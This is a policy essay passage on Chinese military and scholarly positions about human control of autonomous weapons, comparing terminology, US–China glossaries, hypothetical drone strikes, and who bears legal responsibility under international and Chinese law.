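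Communications create a sharper conflict between dependability and human control. The CSET papers report that jamming cuts the links to drones and that long-range links to underwater vehicles are nearly impossible. Some propose better networks, which would help people stay in touch with the weapon, while others propose giving it enough autonomy to work without a link. Either change would make the weapon more dependable in battle, but operating without a link would remove the operator's chance to call off an attack.

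Greater reliability can also weaken the case for restraint. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University argues that current language models are not predictable, stable or safe enough for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that their errors in combat could have grave humanitarian consequences (reported in Yang 2026: *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*, "Jiang Tianjiao on Anthropic and the risks and governance of military AI"). He also has legal and ethical objections, but this one will no longer apply once the models are reliable enough. But an army that halves a weapon's error rate may then use it four times as often, in places where it would not have risked using it before, and kill twice as many people by mistake.

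## How much human control is enough

Chinese officials, officers and scholars nearly all want people to control intelligent weapons, but they disagree about how closely. An officer might look at a truck and approve a drone strike on it. She might instead watch a screen and step in only if something looks wrong. Or she might decide the day before which road the drone can search and for how long, then leave it alone. People call all three "human control", and Chinese terms often don't distinguish between them.

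### The Chinese terms

- 人类控制, "human control", is the standard official term. China's 2022 proposal used it for acceptable autonomous weapons. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The words alone do not specify who exercises the control, or when.
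- 人类主导, "human-led", literally gives people the leading role. Xinhua used a similar English phrase, "human primacy", for Jiang Bin's remarks in March 2026. It concerns rank, so a commander can lead an operation without approving any particular shot.
- 以人为本, "taking people as the root", is the usual Chinese for "human-centred", the word that Li Chijiang applied to military AI at the A Coruña summit, as Geopolitechs reported. It is about whose interests the technology serves.
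- 有意义的人类控制, "meaningful human control", translates a foreign phrase. Richard Moyes, director of the campaign group Article 36, coined it, and it emerged from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*.
- 人机协同, "human-machine collaboration", literally means people and machines working in coordination. It describes how they divide the work and leaves open who has the last word.
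- 人在回路中, 人在回路上 and 人在回路外 mean a person "in", "on" and "outside" the loop. (回路 is also an engineer's word for a circuit.) A person in the loop approves each attack, and one on the loop supervises and can intervene. A person outside the loop has no part once the system is launched.

Only the loop terms describe what a person does during an attack. A government that promises human control, human primacy or human-centred AI has not yet chosen one of the loop terms.

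### Two glossaries

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial dialogue on military AI since October 2019. They had met 14 times by June 2026, and each side had published three reports on terminology, according to the Tsinghua centre's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States").

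The first pair of glossaries came out on 30 August 2024. Fourteen people wrote the Chinese one, *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024) ("Interim results of research on AI terms"). They included Zhu Qichao and an engineer from the National University of Defense Technology, two scholars who had worked at the PLA's National Defense University, and Xiao Qian and Qi Haotian. Brookings (2024) published the American experts' definitions, which the experts stress are not official. They have since added terms twice.

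| Term | Tsinghua group | American experts |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | A person gives the final confirmation at key points, such as verifying the target, locking on and just before the strike | Operators make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful; designers, testers and trainers have made effective control possible |
| Controllability | Human judgement enters development, deployment and use; people can supervise, intervene, suspend or terminate, and remain finally responsible | People can understand, regulate and manage the system's decisions and output |
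| Intelligent weapon | A weapon with some autonomy in deciding, identifying, tracking and attacking; people should keep the "necessary" ability to intervene in highly autonomous ones | An unmanned system that can act autonomously in a given context |
| Checking a target | The AI system verifies the target and confirms that the law of war and the rules of engagement allow an attack | A review of whether the target still serves the objective, is accurately located and may lawfully be attacked |

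The two definitions of meaningful human control would lead to different judgments about the same weapon. Suppose a commander studies a road, confirms that only army trucks use it, and launches a well-tested munition to attack trucks there for one hour. The weapon could pass the American test because she has made an informed decision, but it would fail the Chinese one because nobody confirms each strike.

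An officer could click "confirm" on a screen three times for every target, with no picture of the target and no time to ask for one. The Chinese wording allows this because he has given the final confirmation at each key point, but the American wording does not, because he lacks the information to judge whether the attack is lawful.

The Chinese definition is about the moment of control and the American one is about its quality. A strict standard would require both.

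The Tsinghua group also define "human control" more broadly than "meaningful human control". They treat it as another name for controllability, which covers a weapon's whole life and requires that people be able to intervene, but not that anyone approve a particular attack. China's diplomats use this broader term, so a foreign reader who takes "human control" to mean that a person must approve each attack is probably reading too much into it.

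Their entries on the decision chain are looser still. In them, the AI system identifies the target and then checks that attacking it would be legal. "Action authorization" means granting the system specific powers, within set rules and limits, so that it can decide and act under human supervision. A later step, "decision confirmation", is a further review of the system's decision before it takes effect, but the entry doesn't require a person to conduct it. The entries are compatible with the group's idea of meaningful human control only if a person, rather than another program, always does that review.

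Unfortunately, the group has no entries for "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". Defining these terms would have required the group to say which arrangement it had in mind.

### Whether Beijing says "meaningful"

Some Western and Chinese commentators credit China with a commitment to "meaningful human control". *Preventing Blind Trust* (Modern Diplomacy, 2025) claimed that the Chinese side had begun to define the concept more concretely, while the American side did not use it. *AI's unbound sprint demands governance with purpose* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, lists meaningful human control among the core principles of China's 2021 position paper.

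China's main written positions don't set "meaningful" human control as the standard, though a delegate may have used the word in a meeting. China dismissed the phrase "meaningful human control" as too vague in 2016, and its 2021 and 2022 papers ask only for "human control". Jiang Bin also left out "meaningful" in March 2026, as did Xi and Joe Biden in their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes.

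The Tsinghua group write that "meaningful human control" is "not an official military term" and comes from academic papers. They translate it as 有目的的人类控制, which literally means "purposeful human control". "Purposeful" describes the person's intention, while "meaningful" describes whether the control has any real effect. The group's definition doesn't depend on this difference, but a negotiator who relied on the Chinese phrase alone might misunderstand the English one.

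Modern Diplomacy's claim about the Americans is also wrong if it refers to the experts in the dialogue, who had published a three-part definition more than a year earlier. The claim is more accurate for the US government. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American diplomats told the UN expert group in March 2025 and March 2026 that existing law requires no such standard and that it could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

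Campaigners chose the missing adjective, "meaningful", deliberately. According to Project Ploughshares, it reflects broad agreement that having a person simply approve what an AI suggests is not enough. Without it, a state can claim human control even when an officer only clicks to approve the AI's suggestions.

### Approval, supervision and limits set in advance

If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs her approval for each attack holds fire, while one that she only supervises attacks.

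In a hypothetical example, a unit's munitions select 100 targets in a day, of which 90 are army trucks and ten are civilian vehicles that the software has misidentified. The operator recognises every mistake she has time to check, but she can check only 80 targets, which include 72 trucks and eight civilian vehicles. If a commander instead confines the munitions to a stretch of road that civilians have left and lets them operate unsupervised, they select 60 trucks and one civilian vehicle.

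| Standard | Radio link works | Enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|
| The operator approves each attack | 72 trucks, 0 civilian vehicles | No attacks |
| The operator supervises and can stop attacks | 90 trucks, 2 civilian vehicles | 90 trucks, 10 civilian vehicles |
| The commander sets limits, and nobody watches | 60 trucks, 1 civilian vehicle | 60 trucks, 1 civilian vehicle |

Approval protects civilians best if the operator is careful, but the unit loses the chance to strike 18 trucks because she never gets to them. Supervision is the most effective option militarily, but it becomes the most dangerous if the link fails. Limits set in advance give the same result whether or not the link fails, but they depend on how well the commander knows the road. If refugees start using it at noon, nobody will update the limits.

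These figures assume an attentive operator. If she is tired and lets through everything she sees, approval leads to strikes on 72 trucks and eight civilian vehicles, while supervision leads to strikes on 90 trucks and ten civilian vehicles, with or without a link. In ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), campaigners in the United States warn that supervision can turn into rubber-stamping. They also argue that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so buyers must demand them earlier. Annett and Giordano's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) goes further, arguing that approval of a specific strike comes too late to keep humans in control. Both papers discuss American forces, but their arguments apply to any country's forces.

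An armed force can combine the three. The commander can restrict the munitions to one road, and the operator can still approve each target while the link works. It is harder to decide what the munitions should do when the link fails.

### Who accepts which standard

Hong came closest to requiring human approval to fire, arguing in the 2021 PLA Daily column that humans must keep the "right to fire". The July 2025 article on humanoid robots came similarly close, at least for living targets, since it discussed firing after a human had verified them. The Tsinghua group also described approval when defining meaningful human control, but they were explaining a term, and their definition of an intelligent weapon requires only the necessary ability to intervene.

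China's government asks for supervision. Its 2022 standard requires that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, but not that they approve its attacks. A jammed munition that kept attacking would break this rule, so engineers would have to program the munitions to hold fire when they lose contact. In the example, the unit would then destroy no trucks under jamming, just as if the operator had to approve each attack. Zhu and Long's "circuit breaker" is also a form of supervision.

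Several authors want people to exercise some control much earlier. A researcher at the PLA's Naval Research Academy argued in PLA Daily that people will remain integral to unmanned operations during technology development, mission planning and execution (summarised in Kerrigan, Herlevi and Pollpeter, *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, 2022). The Chinese lawyers who wrote for the ICRC blog also placed duties on both programmers and end users, and neither they nor the researcher treats good planning as a reason to stop monitoring the weapon.

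The minority of Chinese authors who expect war to become too fast for humans to react also expect armies to use weapons that nobody monitors. But few Chinese authors defend a complete absence of human control as desirable.

### The case for "on the loop"

PLA Daily has also published an article whose author argues that keeping a person in the loop to approve each attack is an intermediate stage. The author argues that advances in technology will drive armed forces to command autonomous weapons from on the loop instead. Kerrigan and colleagues, who describe the article, translate its title as "Human-on-the-Loop: The Development Trend of Intelligentized Command Systems".

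The argument would appeal to an officer because supervision is faster than approval, and a supervisor who does not have to deal with every target can follow more of the battle. Also, a commander who sets the aims and keeps a veto still seems to be in command, so the author can defend both human control and greater autonomy in the same article.

But a trend in technology does not determine how much human control the law or morality requires. If supervisors lack the time or information to stop a bad attack, the move towards supervision is a reason for concern. And if armies give up approval because people are too slow, they may also give up supervision for the same reason. In the reef example, the operator got her first alert only after the vessel had fired. Advocates of "on the loop" control therefore need a reason other than speed to stop at supervision.

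Responsibility might provide a standard for how much human control is enough. If only a human commander can be held responsible for a war, as PLA Daily maintains, the commander needs real power over the outcome, however fast the weapons become. A supervisor who has a formal veto but cannot use it in practice would not meet that standard.

### Counting the commander's final authority

Lim measured how often this point appears in the newspaper. He collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and narrowed them to about 57,000 that touch on AI, command or Party control. He searched the full texts for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted if it explicitly assigned the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

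He found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025, which is 3.4 times as many. Over the same years, however, the number of articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. As a share of that coverage:

45 ÷ 967 ≈ 4.7 percent in 2018

153 ÷ 2,513 ≈ 6.1 percent in 2025

If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, there would have been about 117 articles in 2025. Growth in AI coverage therefore accounts for about 72 of the 108 additional articles, and the other 36 reflect a greater readiness to make the point. Articles that link AI to command also roughly tripled, so the assurance became only slightly more common among them. Lim's conclusion that enthusiasm for AI has not crowded out the assurance is well supported, but the figures don't show that the PLA has become much more insistent on human control.

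Lim says that the counts show how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way, and are no substitute for a close reading of each article. For example, the article on command from "on the loop" discusses "human-in-the-loop", one of his example phrases, as a stage that armies will leave behind. A keyword search could count an article like that as support for keeping a person in the loop.

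The counts also cannot show which standard of control the writers accept. "The commander has the final decision" may mean that the commander approves every strike, or only that he approved the operation beforehand. By Lim's account, the newspaper describes commanders who delegate limited autonomy and keep the authority to intervene. Under that standard, commanders supervise within limits set in advance, so PLA Daily could print the assurance 153 times a year while the PLA bought weapons that attack without approval for each strike. In addition, many of the articles are about software that advises headquarters, which raises different problems from a munition that selects a target.

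### The Party's control and the civilian's safety

A political officer who wants the PLA to obey the Party and a lawyer who wants to protect civilians can both ask for human control. Both have good reason to oppose a weapon that doesn't follow orders and to want a reliable way to stop it. But they would want different things from human control if the orders themselves endangered civilians.

Suppose headquarters orders a drone crew to destroy a command post, and the operator sees a school bus pull up beside it. Humanitarian law requires her to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the harm to the children would be excessive. The lawyer wants a human operator mainly so that she can make this decision. A political officer who worries mainly about disobedience would still see a problem in a junior officer overruling headquarters, even if he accepted that she was right about the law.

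The lawyer and the political officer would disagree even more about an "ethical governor". If the software blocked the weapon from firing because it had detected the bus, the lawyer might be delighted, but the political officer would think the machine had disobeyed its commander.

They might also disagree about who should hold the switch. Keeping it at headquarters strengthens the chain of command, but the operator may be the one who can see the bus. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times on crisis hotlines, says that China's rigid hierarchy discourages low-ranking officers from taking the initiative with their American counterparts. If weapons operators were similarly reluctant to act on their own, one might ask permission to stop an attack and get it only after the munition had hit. This is speculation, but exercises could test it.

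Some of the difference appears in the glossaries. The Tsinghua group define a commander's decision as one he makes after receiving his superiors' task and understanding their intent. Their definition of command and control in joint operations covers personnel as well as combat, including limits on how each person may use his authority. The Brookings experts separate command, the authority to give orders, from control, which people or systems may carry out on a commander's behalf. Neither definition mentions the Party, and American officers also follow their superiors' intent, but the Chinese entry does not include an operator's freedom to refuse.

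Concern for Party authority could even favour less human judgement, because a leader who distrusts his officers may prefer a machine that does exactly what he wants. *China's AI Arsenal*, by researchers at CSET, suggested that China's leaders might use AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim found almost no support for this idea in PLA Daily, whose writers insist that AI cannot replace the commander. But an inexperienced commander can keep his formal authority and still accept whatever the software recommends, because he doesn't know enough to object.

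It is hard to establish how far Party control motivates the authors. In Lim's corpus, arguments about commanders and the battlefield outnumber arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one. This is evidence against reading every mention of human control as a coded demand for loyalty to the Party. But Lim warns against making too much of the ratio, because professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the PLA. He adds that defending the commander's role may also protect officers from political interference. If so, some authors who write about human control may be defending their profession against the Party as well as against algorithms.

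### Proposals for a shared standard

In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* set out an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries should do. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wrote the American view, and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wrote the Chinese one. A Reuters report in The Straits Times describes their proposals.

Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications or its strategically important infrastructure. Her reason is that the target country might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

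Jiang proposes red lines that would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare systems. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, because one side's automatic defence may look like an attack to the other.

The two authors agree on much, but mostly about rare and catastrophic decisions. Human approval is easiest to require for those, because a head of state can approve a nuclear launch but nobody can approve every shot in a drone battle. Sisson's rule also applies to starting an attack, so it appears to leave open how much people must supervise an AI once the attack is under way. The proposals Reuters reported would not settle what a munition on a road may do.

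Jiang's most useful suggestion for ordinary weapons is a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He fears that both countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy, and the glossaries show that he is right to worry. Suppose the two governments signed a promise of meaningful human control, each relying on its own experts' definition. The commander with the one-hour munition would comply under the American definition but not the Chinese one, while the officer who clicks three times would comply only under the Chinese one.

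Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, and the next summit produced even less exact wording. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans "should always be involved" in AI's military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cited a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

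A person can be involved in a military decision without controlling it, as when an officer types in coordinates that software chose and that he has no power to change. Bessent's two statements also differ in scope, since one covers any military decision and the other only major actions. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has defined a major military action or said how much human participation is enough. A single drone strike on a truck might not count as major, and a thousand such strikes in a day might not either if each is judged separately.

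## Who answers for harm done by intelligent weapons

A government can promise human involvement in every attack and still have nobody to punish when an attack goes wrong, because a serious crime usually requires intent or knowledge. If a weapon does something nobody expected, there may be nobody who had either, a problem lawyers call a "responsibility gap".

The Rome Statute shows how the gap arises. Article 8 makes it a war crime to intentionally (故意 in the ICRC's Chinese text) direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing (明知) that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. China is not a party to the statute, but it is bound by Additional Protocol I, which likewise treats an attack on civilians as a grave breach only if it is wilful.

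International law has three forms of responsibility that might apply:

- State responsibility: a state answers for its armed forces' breaches of international law and owes reparation, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime.
- Individual criminal responsibility: a court can punish a person who commits, orders or assists a crime.
- Command responsibility: a superior is guilty if his subordinates commit crimes that he knew or should have known about, and he fails to prevent or punish them.

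### An ambulance on the road

In a hypothetical case, a PLA brigade commander orders an armed drone to search ten kilometres of road for two hours and destroy rocket launchers. The operator launches it as the manual requires. Enemy jamming cuts the link, and the drone mistakes a civilian ambulance for a launcher. It kills the driver, a nurse and two patients.

Investigators find that the programmers trained the software on very few pictures of ambulances. In the manufacturer's tests, one attack in 200 hit a civilian vehicle. The commander had read a summary that correctly gave the drone's accuracy as 99.5 percent.

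In the ICRC post, Chinese lawyers refuse to treat a weapon as a combatant. They argue that people design, build, program and use it, so people must answer for any unlawful results. Otherwise the army could blame a drone strike on a system "error" and close the case.

This argument is sound, but it shows only that the drone is not responsible, not that some person is. If a freak gust carries an ordinary shell into an ambulance, there may be no one to blame. Armies have always had such accidents, and the worry is that autonomous weapons could make them much more common.

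### From the operator to the state

According to the ICRC post, many Chinese researchers think end users should bear primary responsibility. The operator released the drone and was best placed to stop it, but she followed the manual, and the jamming left her unable to see the ambulance or call off the attack. The researchers' legal basis, Article 35(1) of Protocol I, is also thin. It limits the warring parties' choice of weapons but does not establish which of their soldiers should answer for a bad choice.

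According to the post, responsibility for fully autonomous weapons shifts upwards to those who decide to use them. These are normally senior commanders and civilian officials, and they bear individual criminal responsibility for serious violations. The brigade commander chose the road, the hours and the weapon, so he had far more influence over what happened than the operator did, but it is much less clear whether he had a guilty mind.

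The programmers knew best how few pictures of ambulances the software had been trained on. Wu and Qiao included designers among the people who share responsibility, and according to the ICRC post, programmers have a duty to take precautions. Blame is hard to assign, though, because dozens of people may have worked on the software years earlier, and none of them chose the road. An honest mistake in choosing pictures looks like negligence at most. A programmer who had hidden the ambulance failures from the testers would be far easier to blame, because she would have known about a danger that nobody else could see.

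The manufacturer can correct the fault in every drone it has sold, which is a good reason to make it pay for failures. In this case, though, it reported the error rate honestly, and the army decided where to use the drone. The ICRC post proposes a convention under which states, rather than companies, would be responsible for the design and programming of highly autonomous weapons, and for making or transferring AI weapons unlawfully.

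The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. According to the post, states are responsible for serious violations attributable to them, and Article 91 of Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. Pacholska (2022) argues in the *Israel Law Review* that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique issues for state responsibility. The American lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would also hold the state responsible rather than an individual.

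State responsibility removes the need to find a guilty person, but someone must still show that the state broke the law. China could argue that the attack was a reasonable mistake and therefore not a violation. If it lost, taxpayers would pay the compensation, and the officer who chose the drone might not be affected.

The post's proposals amount to a rough form of graded responsibility. As a weapon becomes more autonomous, responsibility shifts from the operator to the commander and the state. The post does not cover how a court should divide the blame in a particular case.

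### What the commander knew

A commander cannot be convicted under command responsibility for a drone's actions alone, because the doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. Spadaro points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the doctrine assumes a relationship between people, and that controlling a weapon is a different kind of control. A commander can train a soldier, order him to stop and have him court-martialled, but can do little of that with a drone. The doctrine would still apply if the drone's operator deliberately sent it after ambulances and the commander let her.

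The requirement of knowledge can also make it harder to hold commanders responsible. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) considers the argument that a commander who knows what a system can do "should have known" what it would do. The paper does not rule out this argument under the Rome Statute, but notes that a system acting at machine speed may give the commander no warning before the harm occurs.

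A better case for blaming the commander rests on his decision to launch the weapon. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that he had control because he could choose whether to activate it, and that he could foresee mistakes because he knew it would act on its own. On this view he is morally to blame even if he could not predict the particular mistake.

This is only partly persuasive, because almost every weapon can foreseeably go wrong. If that were enough for blame, a commander would be culpable for every misfire, however careful he had been. Blame must also depend on how likely the harm was and what he did to prevent it.

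The scale of use makes a large difference here. Suppose that each drone makes one attack, and that the error rate of one in 200 holds in combat. If the commander launches a single drone, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is 0.5 percent. If he launches 1,000, he should expect five such hits:

1,000 ÷ 200 = 5

The chance of at least one is over 99 percent, assuming the errors are independent:

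1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

A commander who launches 1,000 drones on a road with civilian traffic does not intend to hit an ambulance and cannot say which drone will do it, but he can hardly claim to be surprised when one does. Many lawyers read "wilfully" in Protocol I as including recklessness, which means knowingly accepting a serious risk. A prosecutor could argue that the launch was reckless, though the same argument about one drone would be weak. The defence would reply that the military advantage justified the risk, as it might for artillery.

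In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) argues that targeting mistakes will not always leave a gap in accountability. The 1,000-drone example supports her argument because someone in it knew enough about the risk to be reckless. A gap is more likely to remain when each person took reasonable care and a combination of small faults caused the harm.

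### Two articles by civilian academics

Two recent articles in *Science and Technology Review* (科技导报), a journal of the China Association for Science and Technology, discuss the problem at more length than most PLA newspaper columns do. Their authors work at civilian universities.

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical thinking on the application of AI in military*, treat the attribution of responsibility as one of the main ethical problems of military AI, along with identification technology, moral judgement and disasters caused by loss of control. They want to rule out AI causing a major human catastrophe, keep reducing the "accountability gap" (问责差距) and technical weaknesses, and encourage international discussion. They group the gap with technical weaknesses, as something people can gradually reduce. People can gradually fix poor record-keeping, but better records won't establish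 intent when nobody intended the harm.

All four authors hold civilian posts at Dalian Medical University. One of them, He Jie, is a lecturer in its student affairs office who studies military affairs and defence education. The journal's record lists support from a key CMC project on military theory. The CMC was evidently willing to fund such research by people who write about accountability, though this does not mean it accepts their conclusions.

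The other article is *进攻性人工智能的道德考量与全球治理* ("Ethical considerations and global governance over offensive AI"), by Wang Yingming and Shi Chao (2025). Wang is a master's student and Shi an associate professor at the School of Marxism Studies of China University of Petroleum in Qingdao. They use "offensive AI" to mean systems that people misuse to gather information and carry out malicious attacks. The term covers deepfake fraud and malware as well as weapons, so some of their argument is hard to apply to a drone.

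Wang and Shi argue that responsibility is hard to assign when a system is a "black box", because people cannot tell whose choices produced its decision. Quoting another Chinese scholar, they add that robots feel neither pain nor pleasure, so punishing them would be meaningless. They conclude that nobody can actually and fairly bear moral responsibility for a catastrophic wrong decision, which makes it hard to ban such systems, review them or hold anyone accountable for them.

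The ICRC post insists that some human must answer for the harm, whereas Wang and Shi doubt that any human can fairly be held responsible. Their doubt is too broad, because the black box hides the software's reasoning but not the commander's. Investigators can still find out what the commander read and how many drones he launched.

Their remedy is human "moral sovereignty" (道德主权) over machines. This would include a common risk scale with measurable levels, regulators with clearly divided responsibilities, and tests of each system in its intended use before a state deploys it. They also want systems that investigators can trace and audit, and ethics training that makes developers take responsibility for what they build. The division of responsibilities is the most promising proposal, but they do not specify which duties belong to the commander, the developer or the regulator.

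They also want engineers to give machines something like human moral reasoning, and they describe offensive AI as a transitional form between a "pure tool" and a "moral subject". This is in tension with human moral sovereignty, because the more people treat the drone as a moral reasoner, the easier it becomes to say that the drone made a bad choice.

Wang and Shi seem to lack inside knowledge of weapons. Their examples of military AI include SAGE, an American air-defence network from the 1950s, and the MQ-9 Reaper, which a crew normally flies by remote control.

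### What Chinese law provides

If the PLA prosecuted anyone over the ambulance, it would probably look first at Chapter X of the Criminal Law, on servicepersons' breaches of duty. China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) gives the chapter in English as of December 2020. These are the articles most relevant to the drone or to the treatment of civilians and prisoners:

| Article | Conduct | Prison term, or heavier penalty |
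|---|---|---|
| 421 | Disobeying an order in wartime and endangering an operation | 3 to 10 years; 10 years to death for heavy losses |
| 425 | Neglecting one's duty as a commander or while on duty, with serious consequences | Up to 3 years, or 3 to 7 if especially serious; at least 5 in wartime |
| 427 | Abusing one's office by telling subordinates to breach their duty, with serious consequences | Up to 5 years; 5 to 10 if especially serious |
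| 436 | Breaking the rules on using weapons and causing a serious accident | Up to 3 years; 3 to 7 if especially serious |
| 446 | Cruelly injuring innocent residents or plundering their property in a wartime area of operations | Up to 5 years; up to death in the worst cases |
| 447 | Freeing a prisoner of war without authorisation | Up to 5 years; at least 5 if serious |
| 448 | Maltreating a prisoner of war, in grave circumstances | Up to 3 years |

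Article 446 comes closest to a war crime against civilians, but its word "cruelly" fits a massacre much better than a recognition error. Article 436 fits the drone case better. It does not require intent to harm, but it does require a violation of the regulations on using weapons, so the operator who followed the manual would have a good defence. The commander might be charged under Article 425 if his duties included checking the road for ambulances.

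Article 450 applies the chapter to soldiers, PLA civilian staff and other people who perform military tasks. The chapter would therefore cover a programmer on the PLA's staff but might not cover an engineer at a private company.

The Criminal Law also has a responsibility gap. Article 15 defines negligence to include failing to foresee harm that one should have foreseen. Under Article 16, harm from a cause that a person could not foresee is not a crime. The defendants would surely argue that nobody could have foreseen this ambulance, and the prosecutor would point to the test results to show otherwise.

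None of Chapter X's articles uses the term "war crime" or sets out command responsibility. Article 427 punishes a commander who instructs his subordinates to breach their duty, but not one who merely fails to stop them. Article 425 might cover that failure if it counted as neglect of duty. Derechos' *Domestic implementation of international law*, a compilation by a human rights group, lists no specific Chinese provision on genocide, crimes against humanity or aggression, and cites Article 446 under war crimes. Chinese courts can therefore punish some of what other countries call war crimes, but under offences designed for military discipline.

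Lesser failures come under the PLA's Discipline Regulations. The CMC's latest version took effect on 1 April 2025, according to Xinhua. The rules govern officers, other ranks, reservists and civilian members, and descend from the Red Army's rules of 1927 (Lamont 2025, *The “10 Disciplines” of Chinese Military Law at the Unit (danwei) Level*). The new version refines the conditions for punishment and specifies when the PLA will tolerate an error and excuse the person who made it.

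Tolerating honest errors makes sense because officers who fear punishment will hide faults in new equipment. But if the exemption covered an officer who relied on an approved drone, the discipline system might have nobody to punish for the harm to the ambulance either.

Soldiers also need to know what the law of war requires of them. *The PLA and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), from the Stockholm institute ISDP, found that the PLA had made the main treaties part of its training but needed to write more of their provisions into its regulations. The content of those regulations matters especially for Article 436. Ignoring an ambulance can be a crime under that article if the regulations on a drone require the operator to check for ambulances, but probably not if they cover only launch procedures.

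### Answering to victims and answering to superiors

The nurse's family would want to know why the drone attacked, and would probably want compensation, an apology and perhaps a trial. The commander's superiors would want to know whether he followed orders, whether the attack hurt the operation and whether the other drones have the same fault. Both groups want accountability, but an inquiry could satisfy the superiors without giving the family anything they want.

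Chapter X is mostly about responsibility to superiors. Article 420 defines all the chapter's crimes by the danger they pose to "the military interests of the state". The ambulance strike can meet that definition because it disgraces the army and helps the enemy's propaganda, but the nurse's death counts only indirectly. The penalties reflect the same priority, since a soldier who frees a prisoner without permission can face a longer sentence than one who maltreats him.

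The difference would be clearest if the link had worked. Suppose the operator sees the ambulance and calls off the attack against orders, and a real launcher then escapes and kills 20 PLA soldiers. She has done nothing wrong to the people in the ambulance. But under Article 421 she could face at least three years in prison for disobeying an order, and nothing in Chapter X expressly excuses a soldier who refuses an unlawful order. A court might still find that the order never covered ambulances, but she would have only a few seconds to decide whether to take that risk.

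Chinese texts on military AI seldom specify to whom people must answer. The foreign ministry called humans the "final subject of responsibility" in 2021, and PLA Daily says that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war. Neither statement provides any remedy for victims. Article 91 of Protocol I obliges a state that breaks the rules to pay compensation "if the case demands", but it gives the victims themselves no court in which to claim it.

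An army that takes responsibility to superiors seriously may still protect civilians if it treats their deaths as failures of command. Many armies rely heavily on this. It works less well when a strike that kills civilians also achieves its purpose. If the drone had destroyed a launcher and the ambulance next to it, the superiors might have recorded a success.

### Whether naming the commander closes the gap

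Making the commander answer for every drone he launches stops him from shifting the blame to the operator or the software, so he has good reason to ask how often the drone fails and to keep it away from roads that ambulances use. This works even if he is never punished, as long as he believes he could be.

But it works only if he can get honest answers and act on them. If the summary had left out the ambulance failures, and headquarters had ordered him to use the drone that morning, he could have prevented the strike only by disobeying. Punishing him would satisfy the demand for a culprit without making the next strike any less likely. It could even make things worse, because officers who expect blame for accidents that they cannot prevent have a strong motive to alter the logs. (False reporting that endangers an operation is itself a crime, under Article 422, but a frightened officer may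 think it the smaller risk.)

Insisting that the commander is responsible therefore closes the gap only if he had the power to hold the drone back and knew, or could easily have learned, that it was likely to hit civilians. If he lacked the knowledge or the power, blaming him hides the gap, because the fault lies with whoever withheld the test results or gave the order, or with no individual at all. If no individual is at fault, the state should still compensate the family, but no court could fairly convict anyone.

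Chinese law could narrow the responsibility gap without a new theory of guilt. The PLA could require every commander to read a drone's error rates for ambulances and other protected vehicles, check what is on the road, and record why he judged the risk acceptable. A commander who skipped these steps and caused deaths could then face prosecution under Article 436, regardless of how the drone chose its target. The PLA does not publish its rules for particular weapons, so it is unclear whether they already include such a requirement.

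## Whether civilian AI rules reach the military

China's rules for civilian AI already include some of what an investigator would need after the ambulance strike. Under ethics measures that ten government bodies adopted in March 2026, developers should log enough about a system to make it traceable, and should ensure that users can intervene in its basic operation. Nothing in China's main AI rules clearly applies these requirements to the PLA. At least on paper, the requirements do cover the universities and companies that work for the PLA, though secrecy or the handover of the weapon can end that coverage.

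### Two rule-makers

Article 89 of China's constitution has the State Council, China's cabinet, direct the civilian ministries. Article 93 puts the CMC in charge of the armed forces, where its regulations apply. The ministries get their authority from the State Council, which does not command the PLA, so the science ministry can't order a PLA institute to set up an ethics committee. The national legislature could require one by statute, and the Party leadership could also order one.

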